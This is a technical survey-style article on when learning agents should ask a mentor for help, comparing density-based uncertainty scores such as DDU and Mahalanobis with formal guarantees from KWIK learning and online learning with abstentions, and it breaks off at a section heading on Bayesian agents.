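# What formal guarantees about asking for help demand of an uncertainty signal

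## Agents that ask for help and the density scores that could trigger it

A machine-learning system can act alone on the inputs it handles well and ask for help with the rest. The helper is the mentor, a person or trusted policy that supplies the right answer or action when asked. Papers also use the terms expert, oracle and demonstrator. This arrangement is useful when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of autonomous cars and medical diagnosis, and argues that automated systems should pass novel or ambiguous inputs to an expert. But each request for help, or query, takes up some of the mentor's scarce attention. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this trade-off, in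 which an agent trains without an expert and must then choose between acting and handing over control in a changed environment.

The deferral rule determines whether the agent answers each input itself or asks for help. In its simplest form, it compares one number, the uncertainty signal, with a threshold. Suppose an agent sorts photographs of mushrooms into two species, one edible and one poisonous, and a mycologist is on call as the mentor. If a photograph's signal is below the threshold, the agent names the species itself. Otherwise, it queries the mycologist and uses the reply. With signals of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the agent answers for the first and third photographs and queries for the second. Raising the threshold reduces the number of queries.

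Such a rule is easy to build. A formal guarantee for it is a theorem that, under listed assumptions, limits how many errors the agent will make or how many times it will ask for help. Whether a theorem applies depends largely on the signal. Density scores, a popular family of signals, measure how thinly the training data cover the region around an input, and computing them takes only one pass through one network.

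### Lack of data and noise in the outcome

An agent can be unsure because it has seen too little data or because the outcome itself varies. The first kind is called epistemic uncertainty, and an agent trained on photographs of two mushroom species has it when shown a third. The second kind is called aleatoric uncertainty. If the two known species look the same in poor light, identical photographs will carry different labels, and even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict the outcome with certainty (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*). *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by what happens after more training. Epistemic uncertainty is high at an unseen input and falls once that input joins the training set, while aleatoric uncertainty does not change. The difference matters for asking for help because a mentor's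 answer about the third species teaches the agent something, while a mentor who sees only the same dark photograph may have to guess too.

### The density score of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Any classifier already provides an obvious uncertainty signal. Its last layer, the softmax, outputs a probability for each class, and the entropy of those probabilities is high when they are spread evenly. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this signal on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and an equal number of deliberately ambiguous ones. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. But on pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, it could take any value, and networks that differed only in the randomness of their training gave different values for the same picture. An agent using this signal would ask for help with an ambiguous digit but might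 confidently classify a shoe as a digit.

Their alternative, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses the feature vector $z = f_\theta(x)$ that the network computes from an input $x$ and passes to its last layer. The feature map $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before that layer. DDU fits a probability distribution to the feature vectors of the training data and treats low density under that distribution as a sign of novelty.

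The first step is to train the classifier in the usual way but with two constraints on its layers. Residual connections make a layer output its input plus a correction, $x' = x + g(x)$, so that a change in the input tends to survive. Spectral normalization rescales each layer's weights to cap the factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. Together they should keep distances between features in rough proportion to distances between inputs,

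$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d\big(f_\theta(x_1), f_\theta(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2),$$

and so prevent feature collapse, in which novel inputs land on the features of familiar ones. Other routes to the same inequality exist, but van Amersfoort and colleagues found this one more stable than a penalty on gradients and far cheaper than networks that can run in reverse. Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the shortcuts that shrink an image on its way through the network. The standard shortcut reads only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two patch, and they replaced it with an average over the patch.

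Much of this is encouraged rather than guaranteed. The textbook argument for the left-hand inequality requires the correction $g$ to stretch distances by a factor below 1. The Dirty-MNIST experiment used a cap of 3 on each layer, which is too loose for the argument to apply.

After training, the weights stay fixed. One pass over the training set yields a feature vector for every example, and for each class $c$ the user computes the mean $\mu_c$ of its vectors, their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the data. These define one Gaussian per class, and the density score of a new input is the logarithm of their weighted sum:

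$$\log q(z) = \log \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c), \qquad \mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\Sigma)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\big)}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d \det\Sigma}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The fit needs no examples of novel inputs.

Suppose the mushroom agent's feature map has two outputs. The edible species has mean $(0,0)$ and variance 1 in both directions. The poisonous species has mean $(6,0)$ and variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, so its cloud of points is long and flat. Each species makes up half the data. Four new photographs score as follows.

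| Photograph | Features | Log density |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the edible species | (0, 0) | −2.52 |
| Equally likely to be either species | (2, 0) | −3.84 |
| Three units from the poisonous mean, along its long axis | (9, 0) | −3.66 |
| Three units from the poisonous mean, across it | (6, 3) | −20.52 |

The last two photographs are equally far from the poisonous mean, but only the fourth is unusual, because poisonous mushrooms vary a lot along the first axis and hardly at all along the second. Mukhoti and colleagues set the threshold from the training data, flagging any input whose density is lower than that of 99 percent of the training examples. Here a threshold of −7.14 flags at most 1 percent of inputs from the fitted mixture, and the agent queries only for the fourth photograph.

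It therefore acts alone on the second, where edible and poisonous are equally likely. This is the intended behaviour of a density score, which measures lack of data and ignores noise. DDU uses the softmax entropy to measure ambiguity. Low density means the input is novel, high density with high entropy means it is familiar but ambiguous, and high density with low entropy means the prediction can be trusted. The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but the parameters that best describe the features are generally not the ones that give the best-calibrated predictions, so DDU leaves prediction to the softmax layer.

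The sign of the score is easy to get wrong. The code listing in the DDU paper stores the log density as epistemic uncertainty and flags inputs at or above the threshold, which reverses the rule in the paper's text. Inverting the covariance matrix can also be a problem. The Wide ResNet, a common image network, has 640 features, while the image collection CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 points in 640 dimensions has no inverse, so the implementer has to add a small constant to its diagonal. The score of an input that deviates in a direction without data then depends heavily on that constant.

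### Distance to class centroids

DDU simplified an earlier method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification or DUQ, which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, built on radial basis functions, that is, functions of the distance to a centre. DUQ has no softmax. Each class has a centroid $e_c$, a vector of length $n$, and a weight matrix $W_c$, and the network computes

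$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f_\theta(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ a length scale that the user sets. The value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_c$, and an agent would query when even that value is small. Training pulls each example towards its own centroid and away from the others, while the centroids follow a moving average of their examples.

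Instead of spectral normalization, DUQ uses a penalty that keeps the length of the gradient of $\sum_c K_c$ near 1, so that the function is neither too steep nor too flat. Penalizing only steepness worked clearly worse on a two-dimensional test problem. DUQ's inventors call their explanation for this speculative, because the penalty does not constrain some directions of change in the input. They also had no formal way to distinguish lack of data from noise. An input halfway between two centroids gets a low value from both, much like an input far from every centroid, so a deferral rule based on DUQ asks for help in both cases and cannot distinguish them.

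### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually judge novelty scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They score one set of familiar test inputs and one set of novel inputs from another source. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of novel inputs that score above it against the share of familiar inputs that do. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

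AUROC depends only on the order of the signals, so it cannot determine a threshold for asking for help. Suppose four familiar inputs have signals 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two novel ones have 4 and 7. The novel input has the higher signal in seven of the eight pairs of one novel and one familiar input, so AUROC is 0.875. Adding 100 to every signal leaves AUROC unchanged but raises the number of queries from two to six under a deferral rule with its threshold at 5.

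It also does not limit the number of queries. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the Mahalanobis score, a close relative of DDU in which all classes share one covariance matrix and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean. One version first scales every feature vector to length 1. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as the familiar data and nature photographs from iNaturalist as the novel data. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar photographs, it also accepted 22 percent of the novel ones. At those rates, an agent that receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, makes about 573 queries, 495 of them about familiar inputs, and acts alone on 22 novel ones. If half the inputs are novel, the AUROC is the same, but the agent makes about 4,139 queries and acts alone on 1,111 novel inputs.

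This AUROC does not count errors on familiar inputs. The CIFAR-100 network of Mukhoti and colleagues misclassified 19 percent of its familiar test images, and it would have done so even with an AUROC of 1 against every other dataset.

A deeper problem is that detecting novelty and avoiding error call for different scores. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the best score for each of several tasks. For detecting novelty it is the ratio $p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$, which does not depend on the agent's loss. A density score is this ratio with a constant numerator, so it is the best detector only if novel inputs spread evenly over the feature space. For acting only where the expected loss is low, the best score is the expected loss itself, which is the sum of a part from noise, $A(x)$, and an avoidable part from the model's own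 shortcomings, $E(x)$. If a designer wants the agent to act as often as possible within separate limits on the total loss and on the avoidable part, the best rule compares $(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)$ with a threshold, for some $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. Neither $A$ nor $E$ is a density, but low density can stand in for $E$ where thin data and avoidable error go together, and someone has to show that they do.

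A novel input does not always call for help. In an example from the DUQ paper, the label depends on the sign of one variable, and a second variable has no influence. An input whose second variable is a thousand standard deviations from the mean is extremely novel. A doctor would want to see it if that variable is a medical reading, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it and a query would be wasted. It is impossible to tell from the training data which case holds.

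The mismatch also appears in experiments. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, where the spread of human answers gives an estimate of the noise. Some methods ranked near the top by one criterion and near the bottom by another.

### How density scores rank

In 2020 van Amersfoort and colleagues reported that DUQ matched or beat a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks with averaged outputs, on standard pairs of image datasets. A year later DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979 with CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as familiar data and pictures of house numbers as novel data. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.977, softmax entropy 0.944 and DUQ 0.937. Even then, DDU did worse on a harder test, with ImageNet as familiar data and ImageNet-O as novel data. It scored 0.594 on a residual network and 0.517 on an older design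 without residual connections.

Current comparisons give mixed results. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues tested more than twenty methods under one protocol, using "near" sets that resemble the training classes and "far" sets that do not. In the table, the plain network is an ordinary classifier, and the credal wrapper turns an ensemble's outputs into a set of candidate probability distributions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
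|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU is about as good as an ensemble with a fraction of the compute. On ImageNet, it is slightly better than the plain network on inputs far from the training data, but almost ten points worse on near ones. The drop on near inputs should worry a designer most, because an agent is likely to mistake those inputs for something it knows.

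The plain Mahalanobis score does worse. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.669, the lowest of the seventeen methods that Kim and Yoon compared. On ImageNet it scored 0.802, just below the 0.808 of the simplest baseline, the largest softmax probability. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1, a one-line change, raised its ImageNet score to 0.878, above every other method in the comparison except their own refinement of it, which scored 0.886. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, warns that the reliability of single-network scores also depends on architecture and training choices.

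The ranking of the scores can reverse on other kinds of data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that, on recordings of brain activity, the Mahalanobis score beat the other classifier-based scores under three kinds of disturbance, including shuffled channels.

For agents that act over time, the evidence is thinner. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) injected nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander. Its density scores used the lander's states and movements directly rather than a network's features. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each training point, averaged 0.730, and the Mahalanobis score averaged 0.649. The best detector, which predicted the next state from the current state and action and used the prediction error as its score, averaged 0.874. One fault shows why the density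 scores did worse. When the lander received its readings up to ten steps late, each reading still looked ordinary, so a density over single states could not detect the delay.

### Four promises a guarantee can make

Theorems about asking for help bound errors, departures from the mentor, or the number of queries. They do not use AUROC, and they differ in which inputs they cover.

- A promise of no wrong answers covers every input in a sequence, even one that an adversary chooses: with high probability, each answer the agent gives alone is correct to within a stated tolerance, and the number of queries stays below a stated total.
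- A promise of closeness to a mentor bounds how far the agent's behaviour departs from the mentor's, and how much asking to expect, over the inputs that the agent's own earlier actions help to bring about.
- A promise of few irreversible errors covers one long run of inputs without a fresh start, and keeps both the number of queries and the agent's regret, its shortfall against what the mentor would have achieved, growing more slowly than the run itself.
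- A promise of a bounded average error rate caps the probability of error over new inputs drawn in the same way as a set of calibration examples, with no bound for any particular input and none on the number of queries.

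## Knows-what-it-knows learning, for a promise of no wrong answers

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned the promise of no wrong answers into a precise protocol called KWIK. They were interested in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Those actions affect what the agent sees next, so a theorem that assumes inputs come from one fixed distribution does not apply. KWIK makes no assumption about where the inputs come from.

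The learner starts with a hypothesis class $H$, a set of functions from inputs to outputs. An adversary secretly picks one of them, $h^*$, as the truth. Each round has four steps.

1. The adversary picks any input $x$ it likes.
2. The learner gives an answer $\hat y$ or says "I don't know".
3. An answer must satisfy $|\hat y - h^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$. A single answer outside this tolerance makes the whole run a failure.
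4. After an "I don't know", and only then, the learner observes the true output, possibly with noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$, and the agent may say "I don't know" at most $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$ times, however long the run. Each "I don't know" is a query to the mentor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 200$, an agent may ask up to 200 times. With probability at least 95 percent, every answer it gives without asking is within 0.1 of the correct value, even over a million inputs.

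Two older frameworks give weaker guarantees. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning has a training phase followed by a test phase. Mistake-bound learning has neither phase, and the learner must answer every time.

| Framework | Source of inputs | When the learner sees the true output | What the theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed distribution | During training | Error on later inputs from the same distribution |
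| Mistake bound | An adversary | After each mistake | Number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After each "I don't know" | Number of "I don't know"s, with no mistakes |

A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have asked. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can make the bound exponentially larger.

### Eliminating hypotheses

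The enumeration algorithm works for any finite hypothesis class $H$ with noise-free answers. The learner keeps the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every answer so far. If they all agree on a new input, the learner gives their common answer. If they disagree, it asks the mentor and deletes every hypothesis the answer contradicts. Each query removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most $|H|-1$ times.

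Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner does not know who they are. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cem, there are six hypotheses about who has which role. Suppose Ann and Bob come in together. The hypotheses disagree about whether there will be a fight, so the learner asks and finds out that there is one. This leaves two hypotheses, both with Cem as the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob as the instigator. Next, Ann and Cem come in. The learner has never seen this pair, but both hypotheses predict no fight, so it gives that answer without asking. When Ann comes in by herself, the hypotheses disagree, and a second query identifies her as the instigator.

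With ten patrons, there are 90 hypotheses, and the learner makes at most 89 queries. A learner that memorized the answer for each group separately might need 1,024.

### Determined inputs

The pair Ann and Cem was a determined input, one whose answer follows from the data so far, given the hypotheses the learner allows. Infinite classes have determined inputs too. In another example from the same paper, an agent walks through a network of paths. Each edge has a known vector of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of that vector with a hidden weight vector $w$. On its first trip the agent pays 3 for each edge with vector $[1,1,1]$ and 1 for an edge with vector $[1,0,0]$. It has never crossed an edge with vector $[0,1,1]$, but it can calculate the cost:

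$$w\cdot[0,1,1] = w\cdot[1,1,1] - w\cdot[1,0,0] = 3 - 1 = 2.$$

The data don't determine the cost of $[0,0,1]$, however. They imply that $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 + w_3 = 2$, which leaves $w_3$ free to be any number, so the agent has to find out the cost.

An agent that only fitted a weight vector might choose $[1,1,1]$, which matches both observations. It would then estimate the costs of the three available paths at 14, 13 and 14 and always take the middle one, so it would never discover that the top path costs 12. The agent that separates known from unknown costs needs at most $d$ queries when the vectors have $d$ entries, because each queried vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones. With noisy costs, Li and colleagues' bound rises to about $d^3/\varepsilon^4$.

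These examples show what KWIK demands of an uncertainty signal. Let $V_t$ be the version space at time $t$, and measure how far its members disagree about an input by

$$\Delta_t(x) = \sup_{h\in V_t} h(x) - \inf_{h\in V_t} h(x).$$

If $\Delta_t(x) \le 2\varepsilon$, the midpoint of the range is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, so the agent can safely answer. If $\Delta_t(x) > 2\varepsilon$, any answer is off by more than $\varepsilon$ under some hypothesis that fits all the data, and the adversary may have picked that hypothesis. So with noise-free observations, the deferral rule can let the agent act alone only when the signal certifies that the input is determined. The query bound also requires that the signal trigger at most $B$ requests for help in the whole run.

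A density score alone does neither. It depends on where the training inputs lie, whereas $\Delta_t$ also depends on the mentor's answers and the hypothesis class.

### Two ways for density to be wrong

Suppose the unknown function is the distance to a hidden point $c$ in the plane. Li and colleagues show how to learn functions of this kind with three queries. The mentor has said that $c$ is 5 units from $(0,0)$ and 5 units from $(6,0)$, so $c$ is either $(3,4)$ or $(3,-4)$. Every point on the horizontal axis is equally far from both candidates, so the answer at $(1000,0)$ must be 997.01, even though the nearest labelled point is 994 units away. The input $(0,1)$ is only one unit from a labelled point, but its answer could be 4.24 or 5.83.

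A density trigger would make the learner ask about $(1000,0)$ and act alone on $(0,1)$. The unnecessary query wastes the mentor's time, and an adversary could use up any query budget by moving further and further along the axis. The overconfident answer on $(0,1)$ is worse because it breaks the promise of no wrong answers.

Noise can also leave a dense region unsettled. Imagine that the same input arrives every time and its outcome is "yes" with an unknown probability $p$, like a biased coin. The learner must state $p$ to within $\varepsilon$. It queries until it has enough outcomes and then answers with their average. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the learner needs

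$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is $50 \ln 40 \approx 184.4$, so the learner needs 185 observations of one identical input. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it needs 18,445. All the data sit at this one input from the first observation onwards, so its density is already as high as it can be. A density trigger would start answering after a single outcome, with an estimate of 0 or 1. A normalized density measures an input's share of the data, while the bound depends on the number of observations.

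Counting observations of each input is exactly right for a class in which the answer for one input reveals nothing about any other. Suppose such a class has 100 possible inputs. Li and colleagues treat them as 100 separate coins and divide the failure probability among them. At the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, each input needs 415 observations, or 41,500 queries in all. An input's count, which is its share of the data multiplied by the size of the dataset, is then a valid signal with a threshold of 415. But this class allows no generalization, and an agent that looks at photographs hardly ever sees the same input twice. A density score on photographs counts similar images as evidence about each other. Justifying that requires an assumption about how fast the right answer can change with the distance between images, and a later section discusses one such assumption.

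### When distant queries are determined

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues measured how badly distance can track whether an input is determined. Their target function was $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, whose ripples get closer together away from the origin. They took 1,200 training points from a quarter ring between radii 1 and 2.2, and tested on the same quarter between radii 2.2 and 4.

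A program that searches through formulas recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from the training points. The formula's value repeats whenever $u = x^2+y^2$ grows by $2\pi$. The training points cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84, and a distant query counts as determined if subtracting a multiple of $2\pi$ brings its $u$ into that range. At radius 3, $u = 9$ and $9 - 2\pi \approx 2.72$, so the training data contain the answer. At radius 3.5, $u = 12.25$, and subtracting a multiple of $2\pi$ never brings it into the range. Of the distant queries, 56.3 percent were determined, and the formula's error on them was about $10^{-16}$.

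A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an input by its distance from the closest training point, abstained on all the distant queries, more than half of them unnecessarily. It also ranked the queries backwards, since the determined ones were on average farther from the nearest training point (1.16 units) than the undetermined ones (0.82 units). A randomly chosen determined query was farther away than a randomly chosen undetermined one with probability 0.69. An ensemble of six networks did no better. Its members disagreed more about a randomly chosen determined query than about a randomly chosen undetermined one with probability 0.67. The ensemble's average error was above 4 on both groups, although the true function stays between −1 and 1.

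The figure of 56.3 percent applies to a learner that knows only that the output is a function of $u$ that repeats every $2\pi$. If the learner accepts the whole formula, every query is determined, and if it knows only that the function is continuous, no distant query is. In KWIK the hypothesis class is fixed before any data arrive, but here the search found the period in the data, so the certificate is only as reliable as the search. This example proves that a distant query can be determined when a nearer one is not, but a single periodic function cannot show how often distance misleads on ordinary data.

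The detector worked with raw coordinates, and a density score in feature space could do better. If the feature map sent $u$ and $u + 2\pi$ to the same point, the determined queries would land among the training points. But the constraints that DDU uses to prevent feature collapse discourage such a map, because they also keep determined inputs that are far from the training data separate from it in feature space.

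### The price in queries

Under KWIK, some very simple classes can require a huge number of requests for help. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use the class of singletons, functions that are positive on exactly one input. An example is a lock with 20 on-off switches that opens at only one setting. Until the agent has seen the lock open, any untried setting might be the right one, even if hundreds of similar settings have failed. It may have to ask 1,048,575 times. A learner that is allowed one mistake never has to ask, because it can answer "closed" until it is wrong.

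Conjunctions have the same problem. A conjunction is true when every variable on some unknown list is true. With $n$ variables, a mistake-bound learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ queries. For 40 variables, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million queries.

Li and colleagues left open whether some measure of a hypothesis class could predict how many times a learner must say "I don't know" in the worst case. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives such a measure for yes-or-no labels and learners that do not randomize. When the learner may make no mistakes, the worst-case number of "I don't know" answers is exactly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier labels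 leave each new label undetermined.

The number of queries needed can be infinite even for a class with a single unknown number. Suppose a mushroom is edible if its cap is narrower than some unknown width. However many caps the mentor has labelled, a gap remains between the widest known edible cap and the narrowest known poisonous one, and an adversary can always present a cap from inside it. Allowing a fixed number of mistakes does not make the number of queries finite. A neural network with continuous inputs can usually represent cut-offs like this. For such a class, no deferral rule can guarantee both zero mistakes and a fixed number of queries on arbitrary inputs, whatever signal it uses. Storing the weights with finite precision makes the class finite, but the bound of $|H|-1$ queries is then far too large to be useful. According to *reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum,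 it is hard to prove KWIK-learnability for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Linear predictors matter for density scores because the last layer of a network is linear in its features. If the feature map stays fixed, a KWIK guarantee for that layer is conceivable.

### Reliance on the truth being in the class

KWIK also assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the hypotheses in $H$. If it is not, Li and colleagues still want the number of queries to be limited, but the answers no longer have to be accurate. The surviving hypotheses can then agree on a wrong answer without any sign that it is wrong.

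Rocha and colleagues created such a case by removing the sine function from the operators available to their search. The best remaining formula was wrong, but it led its nearest rival by 64 nats (a logarithmic unit of evidence), and a lead of 27 was enough for a clear winner. Only its poor fit to the training data, with a residual of 0.022, showed the error. In a noisy problem, a residual that size could be mistaken for noise.

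Even a tiny violation can be costly. Zhang and Chaudhuri studied the case where the truth differs from some hypothesis in $H$ on at most $l$ inputs. They found a class with only one hypothesis in which an adversary can force unlimited queries from any learner that guarantees fewer than $l$ mistakes. With $l = 1$, the reason is simple: any new input could be the exception, so a learner that may make no mistakes has to ask about all of them. If the learner may make $k \ge l$ mistakes, a finite class needs at most

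$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}$$

rounds in which it asks or errs. For 1,000 hypotheses and two exceptions, this comes to 8,155 rounds with two permitted mistakes and 136 with four.

In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) introduced agnostic KWIK, which relaxes realizability in a different way, by allowing the best hypothesis to have some approximation error. They proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they also found that learning can be much slower, even on simple problems. For a density score, the features would not have to represent the truth perfectly, but the designer would still need a bound on the approximation error, which a density fitted to inputs does not provide.

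### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues keep realizability and allow the learner $k$ mistakes. With one mistake allowed and a million hypotheses, their learner counts how many surviving hypotheses predict each label for each input. If the smaller group has at least 1,000 members, the learner asks. The answer eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so it asks in this way at most 1,000 times. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 members, the learner answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner switches to enumeration, which needs fewer than 1,000 further queries. The total is at most 2,000 queries.

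Allowing $k$ mistakes reduces the bound on the number of queries to $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$. The table below gives the bounds for a million hypotheses, and its last row comes from always following the majority.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with $k+1$ eggs to break. Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out the exact numbers for cut-offs. With 1,000 possible cut-offs, a learner allowed no mistakes may have to ask 999 times, while one allowed a single mistake has to ask or err at most 44 times in total.

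This relaxation helps a density score because the agent can now answer wrongly on up to $k$ dense inputs. In the lock example, a rule that answers "closed" wherever the agent has seen many similar settings makes only one mistake. But someone still has to show that the agent makes at most $k$ mistakes in total across dense regions. The agent also has to learn of its mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues assume that it sees the true label after every round, even when it answered without help. An agent that sorts mushrooms while the mycologist is away does not get this feedback.

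### Paying for each abstention

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, replace the limit on mistakes with a price. A wrong answer costs up to 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount $c$ between 0 and 1. The learner has a list of $K$ experts, each of which combines a predictor with a rule for when to abstain, and in each round it follows one of them. Its regret here is its expected total cost minus that of the best single expert on the list, so the comparison is not with the mentor. Over $T$ rounds with arbitrary inputs, their algorithm keeps the regret below

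$$\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T\ln K}.$$

A density score fits this framework easily. All the experts can share one classifier, and each can abstain when the log density falls below its own threshold. With 100 thresholds, 10,000 inputs and $c = 0.2$, the regret is at most 310, or about 0.03 per input. The theorem holds even if density is a poor signal, but then even the best threshold has a high loss and the agent's loss will be about as high. The theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular input.

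Choosing one threshold is much easier than learning a whole abstention rule. For rules that vary smoothly over a $d$-dimensional space, the regret bound of Cortes and colleagues grows as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. With 640 features and a million inputs, the bound is about 979,000, ignoring constants, which is almost no guarantee.

In this model the learner sees the true label only if it answers, which is the opposite of KWIK. An agent with a mentor sees the label when it asks, so a designer who wants to use the bound must check that labels arrive after the agent acts alone.

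### Free abstentions on unusual inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel et al., 2023) introduced a more recent relaxation that limits the adversary. Some inputs are clean draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the others. All labels are correct, but the learner does not know which inputs are clean. Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones. This scoring is lenient toward a density trigger's unnecessary queries, because asking about a distant input whose label is already determined isn't penalized if an adversary injected it.

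It also makes the mushroom cut-off learnable. The relevant measure of a class is now its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For cut-offs this is 1, because no cut-off labels a narrow cap poisonous and a wider one edible.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (November 2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, settled much of what is possible in this model. A learner that knows the clean distribution can learn a class of VC dimension $d$ with at most $d\ln(1+T)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes and an expected two abstentions on clean inputs. For $d = 10$ and a million inputs, that is at most 480 mistakes. If the learner does not know the distribution and the adversary fixes the injections in advance, the bounds are on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ clean abstentions,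 for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. No learner can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor for every class. Balancing mistakes and abstentions gives about $\sqrt{dT}$ of each, or roughly 3,200 in the same example. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, had already shown that such a trade-off is unavoidable, but their upper bounds were looser.

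Knowing the clean distribution is therefore valuable, and fitting a density is an attempt to learn it. But the known-distribution algorithm computes the probability that the surviving hypotheses can still label several fresh clean inputs in every possible way, and it abstains if this probability would stay high whichever label $x$ turned out to have. It does not compare the density at $x$ with a threshold. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) calls the access that earlier work assumed very strong, since naively estimating the required quantities would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples.

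Their lower bound shows why a density fitted to a mixed stream is an inadequate substitute. They divide $T$ rounds into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with inputs from a different small set. Only one block is clean, and the learner cannot tell which from the stream. Any abstention falls in the clean block with probability about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and any prediction is wrong with about the same probability, so the expected number of wrong predictions and clean-block abstentions is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, even at VC dimension 1. A density fitted to this stream would make the injected blocks look familiar too.

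Goel and colleagues also give an example in which nearby data are a better guide than strict certification. Suppose positive inputs form at most $d$ separate intervals on a line, and one of those intervals is very rare. Almost any untested point could belong to it, so a learner that answers only when the data determine the label abstains nearly everywhere. A simple alternative is to compare the labels of the closest labelled points on each side, answering if they agree and abstaining if they differ. This rule makes at most $d$ mistakes and about $2d\log T$ abstentions on clean inputs. It uses the neighbouring points' labels as well as their positions, whereas a density score uses only the positions.

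## Bayesian agents that ask when plausible models disagree

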